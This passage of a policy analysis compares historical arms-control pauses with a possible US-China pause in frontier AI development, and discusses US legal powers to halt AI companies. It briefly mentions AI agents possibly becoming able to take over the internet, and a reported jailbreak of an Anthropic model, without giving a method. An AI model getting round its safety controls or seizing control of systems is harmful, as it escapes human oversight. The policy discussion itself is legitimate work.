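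Supporters of GRIT often present this as an example of Osgood's scheme. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. Either way, the offer required little sacrifice or risk. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without sending inspectors. The two countries left out underground tests, which had stalled the earlier talks, and continued them for more than 25 years.

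The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The exchange of concessions faded by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, blamed West German objections, the coming election and fear in Washington that hopes were rising too fast. Soviet leaders had begun to offer concessions of their own, and the administration worried that it would lose control of the process if it had to answer them all.

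### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said the halt would last until 1 January, and longer if the United States also stopped testing (Los Angeles Times (1985)). In December he wrote to President Reagan that if Washington joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to check for cheating, which the Soviets had refused to allow for 25 years. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the halt as propaganda, began to listen.

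The United States still refused to stop testing. White House spokesman Larry Speakes said nuclear weapons remained an important element of the American deterrent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. Gorbachev had promised in March 1986 not to test until the next American explosion. The United States tested on 22 March, but he kept extending the halt, eventually to the end of the year. To US government analysts, his August extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Western critics of Reagan's policy (FBIS Trends (1986)).

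A secret Soviet document suggests that they were partly right. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, dated 8 December 1986, senior ministers and officials recommended resuming tests. They valued the moratorium's political effects but counted 23 American tests since it began, and thought that continuing it might harm Soviet security. To keep the political benefit, they proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then testing about as often as before the moratorium. They also proposed stopping again whenever the United States did. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

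The Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing for almost 19 months without getting the American halt it asked for. The pause had some value. In July 1986, private American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site with Soviet permission, and less than two years after Gorbachev offered inspections, negotiators were finishing a missile treaty that relied on them. But Gorbachev had kept extending the pause after the United States broke its condition by testing, which gave Reagan little reason to believe that refusing to stop would have consequences.

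### Iran's six-month freeze

The clearest case of an interim agreement that led to a final one is the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), which Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Its first step was to last six months, could be renewed by mutual consent and was meant to lead to a final agreement within about a year.

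Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 5%. It had 209 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, this was just short of the amount needed for one bomb. Iran diluted half of the gas and began turning the rest into a powder for reactor fuel. It installed no more centrifuges at its two main enrichment plants and left thousands of installed machines idle. It also stopped work on the main components of the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium.

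The freeze covered the work that would have brought Iran closest to a bomb, which the European deal of 2003 had not clearly done. Some 9,200 centrifuges went on enriching uranium to low levels at the Natanz plant, and research on better centrifuges continued. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a historic mistake.

In return, the six powers let Iran keep selling oil at its existing level, about a million barrels a day, and released some of its frozen oil money in instalments. Some instalments depended on Iran completing steps such as diluting the uranium. The United States and the European Union also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals and precious metals, and all six powers promised not to impose new nuclear sanctions through the UN. Most oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, so Iran still had plenty to gain from a final deal.

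International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had daily access to Natanz and Fordow, Iran's other enrichment plant, and could visit centrifuge workshops for the first time. The agency reported every month, and in November 2014 it noted that Iran was feeding uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5. The United States considered the agreement's text ambiguous and Iran thought the work was allowed, but Iran agreed to stop. A joint commission existed for such disputes, and both governments kept negotiating.

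The negotiators missed their one-year deadline. They extended the interim deal in July and November 2014, each time with new commitments from both sides, and reached the final agreement on 14 July 2015, almost 20 months after the interim deal. The United States abandoned the final agreement in 2018, but the interim deal had worked. Neither side had gained much by delaying, because the most dangerous work had stopped and most sanctions remained.

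The six powers, though, gave Iran money and trade in return for its restraint and did not pause their own nuclear programmes. The United States could hardly ask China to freeze its AI development while American companies continued, but it could offer similar incentives to make a mutual pause more attractive. For example, it could license Chinese companies to rent American chips for a month at a time, and renew the licences only if inspectors reported that China was keeping to the pause. If the deal failed, the United States could cut off rented chips, whereas it could not easily get back chips it had sold.

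### What an AI pause would need

A government is more likely to keep to a pause if it can see that the other side is doing the same. In the nuclear cases, much of this evidence came from air sampling and earthquake sensors, and at Natanz it came from inspectors on site. Training an AI model produces no shock wave or fallout. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. An AI pause would therefore need people or monitoring devices inside data centres, and the two governments would have to decide how much intrusion and expense they could accept.

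Six months was a reasonable term for Iran's pause, because inspectors visited daily and installing centrifuges takes time, but it would be long for AI. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly ignored a mutual pause for six months would close 69% of the gap, compared with 16% in a month. So the two sides might want to renew a pause every month or two, at least at first. Short terms would help only if each side got its evidence about the other before the renewal date, and officials would have to spend much of each term arguing about the next one.

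Kennedy's worry about idle scientists matters less for AI, since safety research and existing products would keep most engineers and chips busy during a pause. A leader could probably restart faster than the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, although a large training run can itself take months. The leader also has to be willing to restart. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. President Clinton extended the American halt in 1993 while warning that he might seek to resume if another country tested. China tested that October, but Clinton did not resume. He could safely hold off because the United States had tested far more often than China, whereas a president in a close AI race would be much less able to wait.

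Pauses are also easier to keep when the reward for breaking them does not grow. In 1961 the Berlin crisis made a display of Soviet strength more valuable, and Khrushchev ended the nuclear test moratorium. Iran's interim deal lowered the reward for cheating, because a country with less uranium enriched to 20% needs longer to make a bomb. If an AI pause covered only the development of new models, both countries would keep building data centres, so a secret programme could move faster each month. An interim agreement on AI could follow the Iran deal by also limiting the number of chips each side installs.

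### A treaty that binds only near danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would have to include the United States and China. Governments would sign it now but pause only if AI became dangerous enough. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need outside audits. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during development, and accredited private bodies could check its developer's security and management. If the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's home country would have to ensure that work on it paused.

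Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch charity, argued in the South China Morning Post that this treaty would solve two problems. Neither country would have to regulate alone, and they would not have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive, since no work would stop until it is close. A government that expects AI to stay manageable for decades could sign without expecting to give up much.

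*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes infrastructure, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button", for preventing training runs above a critical amount of compute.

The hard part is choosing the trigger. Training compute, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses), is easier to measure than capability. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above all of them. A low threshold can only identify which models need auditing. It also needs frequent revision, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Copying a model through distillation has a similar effect. If distillation is worth four times the compute, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, a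 Chinese developer could match an American model at the threshold with a quarter of the compute and avoid the audit.

The audits may not settle whether a model is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that it is also hard to show a model is dangerous, because one that answers hard biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Two rival governments would need evidence at least that clear before either ordered its companies to stop, and each might suspect the other's institute of finding danger mostly in foreign models.

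The treaty could also erase the leader's advantage, because the leader's developers would reach the danger threshold first and have to stop, while the follower could continue to the same point. In Gan's example, the follower would catch up in 12 months. The leader would stay ahead only if it satisfied the auditors within that year and resumed development. The treaty could instead preserve the gap by requiring both countries to stop as soon as either reached the threshold. But Chinese officials already suspect that American proposals for limits are traps, and this one would stop China short of a level that American companies had reached.

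In principle, it's easier to agree on such a rule before anyone knows who will reach the threshold first. But American developers are six to eight months ahead, so both governments can already guess who that will be. If Amodei is right that agents could become able to take over the internet within six to 12 months of September 2026, a developer might also reach the threshold before there is a treaty.

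### Anthropic's lead-dependent rule

Anthropic has adopted a conditional pause, but the condition concerns its own position more than its rivals' restraint. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a narrower promise.

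Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a new rule for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could help researchers compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", but the policy doesn't specify how large that lead must be. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it promises to match their standard and to delay its own work until it does.

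Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Governments have the same worry. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps its rule on when to pause, but adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic may therefore pause in a close race but is not obliged to.

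The rule binds Anthropic most when it is far ahead or when all other developers are already careful. It does not require anything of Anthropic in a close race between careless developers, which is probably the most dangerous case. Because Anthropic's competitors include OpenAI and Google, it could be many months ahead of every Chinese company and still lack a significant lead.

A government that adopted the same rule towards China would have more room to slow down, because its lead is measured against the best Chinese developer and not against other American ones. It would commit to slowing down alone until its lead became too small. But China could not extend the American pause by holding back unless Washington also counted Chinese restraint as part of the lead, which would require the same inspections as a mutual pause.

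## The Washington Naval Conference: a rising leader offers to scrap its ships

In November 1921 the United States offered to scrap 15 capital ships it was still building if Britain and Japan gave up theirs too. Capital ships were battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships with the heaviest guns, and governments judged a navy mainly by how many it had. Within three months the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that limited the building of such ships until the end of 1936. This is probably the closest historical match for an offer a leading AI power might make, although the American advantage in 1921 lay mostly in unfinished ships.

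### The position in 1921

Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States was building faster. In August 1916 Congress had authorised 156 warships, including 16 capital ships. Thomas Buckley writes in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) that by autumn 1921 the shipyards had finished one of the 16, and the other 15 were between 4% and 86% complete. Japan had a programme of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

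Estimates of the resulting naval balance differed. Buckley reports that if the United States, Britain and Japan had completed their building programmes, their tonnage in 1928 would have been in a ratio of about 10 to 11 to 9. But many of the British ships were older. John Maurer, another historian in the collection, cites a projection by the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, that the United States would have 24 modern capital ships by 1928, while Britain would have built 13 since 1916.

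Britain first tried to slow the race by setting an example. At the end of the First World War it stopped building capital ships and cancelled three under construction. Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington in 1919, advised moderate naval spending, expecting the Americans to follow, but they carried on with their 1916 programme. In the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly concluded that it would have to start building again. Britain had attached no condition to its restraint, so the United States could benefit without doing anything in return.

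The American government had its own problem, because Congress might refuse to pay for the ships. Taxpayers wanted relief after the war, and Senator William Borah had proposed that all three countries cut their naval building by half. President Warren Harding wanted a strong navy and hoped that an offer of disarmament would help him get one if the talks failed. He told a journalist that if the other powers refused, "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, wrote in his diary in October that he did not believe Britain or Japan would accept. He expected them to be blamed for refusing.

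### Hughes's offer

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes presented the plan at the conference's opening session on 12 November 1921. Naval officers had not expected it, and the public loved it. The official record, Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, lists the ships by name or class. The table shows what each country would have given up.

| | New ships given up | Their tonnage when complete | Tonnage of older ships scrapped | Total tonnage |
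|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

The American ships were the most advanced, and the United States had already spent over $330 million on them. Britain had spent money on its four new ships but had not started building them. Japan would also have dropped eight ships it had planned but not begun.

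According to The Spectator (1921), a London weekly, Britain would keep 22 capital ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. None of them would start building a new capital ship for ten years, and after that they could only replace old ones within a tonnage ceiling. The ceiling was 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Hughes said he based the ratio on existing strength, and he counted work already done on unfinished ships. The United States therefore received credit for ships that could not yet fight and that Congress might never have paid to complete, which helped it claim equality with Britain.

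Hughes made clear what the United States would do and what it wanted in return. He offered to scrap the ships only "if this plan is accepted", and told the delegates that no country should be expected to make such sacrifices alone. Because the offer was public and detailed, the British and Japanese delegates could not easily reject it without explaining why to their own voters and newspapers.

American yards kept working throughout the talks. The treaty, signed on 6 February 1922 and printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), describes two American battleships as "now under construction". Two days after the signing, the Navy ordered work to stop on the ships that were to be scrapped. It did not sell the unfinished battleships of its newest class for scrap until autumn 1923, after the treaty had entered into force. If the talks had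 collapsed, the United States would have lost no building time and could have blamed the others for the race that followed.

Stopping construction during the talks would have meant little lost progress anyway, because a capital ship took several years to build. Maurer estimates that another year's work would have brought each ship 20 to 25 percentage points closer to completion. At that rate, twelve weeks of work would have added about five points.

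### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

Hughes's list of ships to scrap included the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that Japan had been hurrying to finish. The Japanese delegates said she was already complete and should not count as under construction. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, told Hughes in early December that she had steamed under her own power and entered service two days earlier. He said he could hardly justify scrapping her to the Japanese public, according to minutes quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936.

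The United States gave way in mid-December. A press cable in *The Naval Ratio*, from New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reported that Japan had accepted the ratio without conditions but pleaded to keep the *Mutsu*.

Japan kept the *Mutsu*, which was nearly ready when the freeze was proposed, and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. The United States and Britain then wanted compensation. The United States could complete two of the battleships it had offered to scrap, in exchange for two old ones. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons and would then scrap four others. The British navy had wanted new ships all along, and its commander, Admiral Beatty, had gone home to argue for them against a prime minister who wanted to save money. The treaty also raised the ceilings slightly, to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

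### What Japan received for accepting 60%

Japanese naval planners had long held that they needed 70% of American strength to defend their waters. The 5:3 ratio gave them 60%. Under the final ceilings, the shortfall was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

Kato wanted a concession he could show his own people. He proposed that the United States stop adding to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered similar limits on several Japanese islands. Hughes said he would consider this only as part of a wider settlement that included a new agreement on the Pacific between Britain, France, Japan and the United States. The naval treaty froze bases and fortifications in most of the western Pacific but left out Hawaii and Singapore, where Britain later built a large base.

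This arrangement mattered more to Japan than the missing tenth. After crossing the Pacific, the larger American navy could not easily fight near Japan without bases there for repairs and fuel. Maurer concludes that the arrangement gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The United States gave up little, because Congress showed little sign of paying for such bases. According to Pell's record, Admiral Standley, the American chief of naval operations, said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years and never fortified them properly.

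American negotiators also knew a good deal about how much Japan would concede. The Cipher Bureau, a small New York office run by Herbert Yardley and disguised as a company that made commercial codes, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. The U.S. Army says his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Yardley's 1931 book, *The American Black Chamber*, reprints a cable of 28 November in which Tokyo told its delegates to hold out for 70%, then 65%, and to accept 60% only if they had to, in return for a freeze on Pacific defences.

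Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, treats this as the bureau's most celebrated achievement. *The Black Chamber* (2021), from the National Security Agency, the US government's present codebreaking agency, describes the decrypts as of mixed importance, since some arrived late and repeated what the newspapers had already printed. But it agrees that they helped the Americans push Japan to its minimum position.

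The decrypts may have made less difference than it appears. The historian Sadao Asada, also in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that Kato decided almost as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept, because he thought avoiding war with the United States mattered more than a few ships. Hughes could have reached 60% without the decrypts, though he would have had more reason to worry that Japan might walk out. A government preparing to make an AI offer might also learn its rival's limits by reading the rival's secret messages, and the rival might learn that government's limits the same way.

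Kato Tomosaburo's decision was unpopular in his own navy. His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji, who was no relation, tried to send Tokyo his objections behind his superior's back. When Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji wept and shouted that war with America had begun for him that day. He soon rose to a senior post on the naval staff, and in February 1923 a new defence policy named the United States as the main enemy for both the army and the navy. Tomosaburo died that August.

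### What the treaty did

The talks took 86 days, from Hughes's speech to the signing. The treaty banned new capital ships until November 1931, with a few exceptions such as the two British ships and some replacements for France and Italy. In 1930 the three main powers agreed to extend the ban through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. No other arms control agreement of the period restrained its main target for so long.

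The treaty had no inspectors. The parties promised to tell each other the size of each replacement ship and when they started and finished building it. The treaty also specified how to destroy a ship, including removing the guns, the ammunition and either the engines or the side armour, and set a deadline for each stage. Buckley counts the lack of verification as a weakness, but he dates most of the serious violations to the 1930s, when the political agreement was already failing.

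Rivalry moved to whatever the treaty didn't limit. Hughes had proposed ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but France refused. The British would probably have refused too, since they wanted more cruisers to protect their empire. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each without limiting their number, and Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain wanted 50 to 70 cruisers and the United States would not agree to that many.

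The United States also turned two of its unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, as the treaty allowed. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year in the 1920s. Much of the money saved on battleships probably went into carriers and naval aircraft, which mattered more than battleships in the Pacific during World War II.

Japan left the system in the 1930s. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and its naval officers were demanding equality with the United States. In December 1934 the Japanese government gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of another naval conference in London. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

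Maurer argues that Britain and the United States made a serious mistake by trying to prolong the arrangement instead of using its failure to rouse support for rearmament. But the notice period and the slowness of shipbuilding gave them time to build. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in November 1937 and put it into service in December 1941. By then, Britain and the United States had each completed new battleships.

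### Whether the United States gave up a real lead

American naval officers complained from the start that Hughes had traded real ships for ships that existed largely on paper. Norman Davis, an American diplomat, made a similar complaint in Pell's 1936 record, saying the United States had given up superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability that Japan then broke.

Buckley thinks the United States gave up little, because he doubts Congress would have paid to complete the 15 ships, let alone the smaller ships a battle fleet needs. He concludes that Harding and Hughes turned a potential weakness into a diplomatic asset. In the 1920s Congress did not even pay for all the ships the treaty allowed, which supports his view. Bruce Berkowitz suggested in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have stopped the naval race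 anyway.

Maurer disagrees with Berkowitz. He points out that Lloyd George, the British prime minister, was ready to resume building, and that Harding meant to use a failed conference to win over Congress. He estimates that after another year of work, five of the newest American battleships and two of the battle cruisers would have been more than half finished, which would have made them harder for politicians to give up.

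Some later evidence supports Maurer. After the Geneva conference failed, President Coolidge asked Congress for 15 cruisers, and Congress authorised them in 1929, partly out of anger at the outcome. So a failed conference could make Congress more willing to fund ships, although the navy was far from finishing those cruisers by 1930.

What the United States gave up therefore depends on how much of its programme it would have completed without a treaty. If Congress had stopped paying, Hughes gave up almost nothing and gained equality with Britain. If all three countries had finished their ships, the United States would have had a smaller lead over Japan, 10 to 9 instead of the treaty's 10 to 6. The United States gave up a substantial lead only if it would have completed its ships while the others ran out of money. Many Americans expected this because their country had ended the war as a creditor,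 and it can't be ruled out.

Britain's choice is just as relevant, because Britain had the lead in 1921. It accepted equality in battleships and gave up its alliance with Japan. It probably got better terms than it would have a few years later, because the alternative was an expensive race that it might well have lost. The historian Corelli Barnett, however, calls the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history.

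### What carries over to AI

A leading AI power could make the same kind of offer. It could publish a list of what it would give up and what it wanted in return, and keep its developers at work until both governments signed. A refusal would show the leader whether the other side objected to the principle or the terms, which a general call for restraint would not reveal.

It is harder to find an AI counterpart to the ships on Hughes's list. The three navies kept 50 capital ships between them, each too large to hide, and a shipyard could not build another in secret. An AI model is a set of files, which is easier to hide. The nearest counterparts to the ships are large data centres under construction, which are also expensive and slow to build, and which show up in satellite images. Checking a limit on their construction would not require knowing what the chips inside were doing. But developers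 could also put chips in many small sites or in rented space abroad, and they would keep improving their models with the chips they already had.

Battleships did not help to design their successors, so once building stopped, the 5:3 ratio held for as long as the countries kept their promises. AI now helps to build its successors, so the capability gap between two countries could change even if they froze their chips at a fixed ratio. An exception like the *Mutsu* would also be worth more in AI, because a developer allowed to finish one extra model could use it to speed up all its later research.

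A rival also could not copy a battleship quickly. Even with stolen plans, it would have needed a shipyard, thousands of tons of armour and several years, so the United States could negotiate for three months without much concern for its position. In Gan's example, an AI leader that halted for three months would lose about two fifths of its lead.

Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, which gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage and nearly split the Japanese navy. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so the same principle would give China about 11% of the American figure. To reach Japan's 60% without letting China build more, the United States would have to give up about four fifths of its compute. The two governments are unlikely to agree on either figure, so a deal on compute would need a further concession, like the freeze on Pacific bases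 that helped persuade Japan. The closest equivalent might be an American promise not to tighten chip controls further while the limits last.

Hughes also left naval aircraft out of his plan, because anyone could convert commercial planes into them. Commercial AI chips can be adapted in the same way. If a government banned only the most worrying uses, its rival could move work into the others, as the naval powers moved their shipbuilding into cruisers.

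Hughes could at least be sure that his own side would stop. Private yards were building some of the ships, but the US Navy was their only customer, and no one else could have paid to finish them once it cancelled the orders. AI companies, by contrast, have customers all over the world and would lose money by stopping.

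## Whether a government can hold its AI companies still during talks

An American president who promised China a pause in AI would rely on private companies to carry it out, and their investors expect growth. In the summer of 2026, Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on AI, so a halt would also hurt many people with no direct connection to the industry.

A government would struggle to define what companies had to stop. A company could cancel its largest training run and still make progress, because companies also improve AI by running many small experiments, training their models further with reinforcement learning, and using those models to write code and do research. IFP argues that pacing should target the automation of AI research. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety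 work or to serving customers. But IFP leaves open which activities should count and how long officials would have to decide.

American companies also run data centres abroad. American law can usually apply to them there, but a host government might object to an order that idles data centres it helped to pay for.

A president's signature on an agreement with China would not by itself bind any of these companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts could ignore an international ruling that the United States had promised by treaty to obey, because Congress had not written that promise into domestic law. It also held that President George W. Bush could not order them to comply. To enforce a pause, a president would probably need a power that Congress has already granted or a new law.

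### Powers over development

| Power | Could it stop AI development? | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New act of Congress | Yes, if Congress wrote it that way | Months or years | Good, if presidents enforce it |
| Licensing | Yes, but Congress would first have to require a licence | Quick once a law exists | Good |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by directing chips to other work | Days or weeks | Open to court challenge |
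| Emergency economic powers | Only where foreigners have an interest | Days | Open to court challenge, with yearly renewal |
| Export rules | Not directly | Hours | 18 days in the one case so far |
| Government purchasing | No, though it can punish a company | Weeks | As long as the government wants, unless a court objects |

Congress is slow even when it largely agrees. The House passed a bill on remote access to American chips in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June.

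A statute also depends on a president who wants to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then postponed enforcement for about a year through a series of orders. Chinese officials, who followed that case closely, have good reason to ask whether a future president would enforce an AI law.

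A government that licenses an industry can pause it by withholding licences. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year. No US federal law requires a licence to develop AI. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary tests up to 30 days before a model's release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

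Rasser, a technology policy specialist, wants Congress to create an agency that would review each leading model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency could examine a specific danger within 72 hours and impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless it justified them in writing within 30 days. These powers would mostly cover models that are on sale or about to go on sale. Congress would have to extend them to training and internal use before a president could rely on them for a pause.

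The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks like the most promising existing law. It lets a president direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and the government used it during the Korean War to share out steel, copper and aluminium. A president might order AI companies to devote part of their computing power to cyber defence or safety research, leaving less for building stronger models. The act also protects companies that obey such orders from claims for damages.

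But courts might not accept that a law meant to secure military supplies also allows a president to slow an industry down, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. President Biden used it more modestly in 2023, in an order that required companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Emergency economic powers are less suited to imposing a pause. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. That could stop an American company from taking foreign investment, but it hardly covers American engineers training a model in the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had based on emergency powers. Rasser calls the major questions doctrine central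 to that decision. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive does something of great economic importance, and halting AI development would surely qualify.

A president who acted without any statute would be on even weaker legal ground. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and talks with China could easily last longer than that.

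### The June letter to Anthropic

Export rules are the only one of these powers that the US government has used to take a leading AI model off the market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

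According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Commerce could act so fast because it can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never one this broad.

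The dispute began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safety controls. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. According to David Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weaknesses the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models had them too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, gives the two legal grounds that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it require a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, though this is an odd basis for a letter that covered all foreigners.

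A more basic legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad receives the model's answers but never its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The government could reply that distillation lets foreign developers extract much of a model's ability by questioning it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this would be enough, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

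Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

So Washington can act within hours against a company that chooses to obey. But the letter did not order Anthropic to stop developing anything, and its American employees were legally free to keep training new models. Export rules could slow research mainly by shutting out foreign staff, on whom American labs rely heavily. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the dangers and would, in the long run, make foreign talent very difficult to recruit.

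The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the arrangements that have developed since June as a secret, de facto licensing system for new models. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models because American technology companies objected to restrictions on them. An American developer can therefore face more delay in the U.S. market than a Chinese one. If a pause began with this system in place, American companies would have a strong argument that it was unfair.

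### Control through money

Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. Anthropic went to court and kept developing its models. By June they were powerful enough for another department to treat them as a danger, so losing military business had not stopped Anthropic's development work.

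The government had much more control in 1922 because it was the only customer for battleships. Private yards were building five of the 11 ships that the United States scrapped under the Washington treaty, and the Navy's own yards were building the other six. When the Navy cancelled the private contracts, the government owed the builders for their work, but probably not for the profits they had expected. The Supreme Court excluded such profits from compensation in *Russell Motor Car Co. v. United States*, a 1923 case about a First World War Navy contract.

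After the cancellations, the companies that owned the three private shipyards paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. He claimed credit for the conference's failure and sued the companies for more money. He probably exaggerated his influence, but AI companies have much more to spend on lobbyists than the shipyards did.

Research funding gives a government similar control, but only over the work it pays for. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked privately funded scientists to stop too, but it could not make them. The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

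That pause lasted three years, partly because federal money pays for much of this research and no company was losing customers. Private investors and customers pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so a halt to federal AI grants would mainly affect universities.

### Lawsuits over money and speech

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and an AI company might claim that a pause had taken the value of its data centres. In the closest precedent, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, which favours the government. Courts would consider how long a pause lasted, how much it cost the company and why the government imposed it.

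A short pause that let companies keep selling their existing models would probably survive a court challenge. A company would have a stronger case if it went bankrupt because it had borrowed to build a data centre it could not use. Even then, a company that won would usually get money, not permission to restart.

Free-speech claims could block part of a pause. Several American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and Legion argued that the outputs of Anthropic's models are informational materials, which the emergency-powers act protects. But a limit on how many chips a company may use for training restricts conduct more than speech, so courts would probably uphold it.

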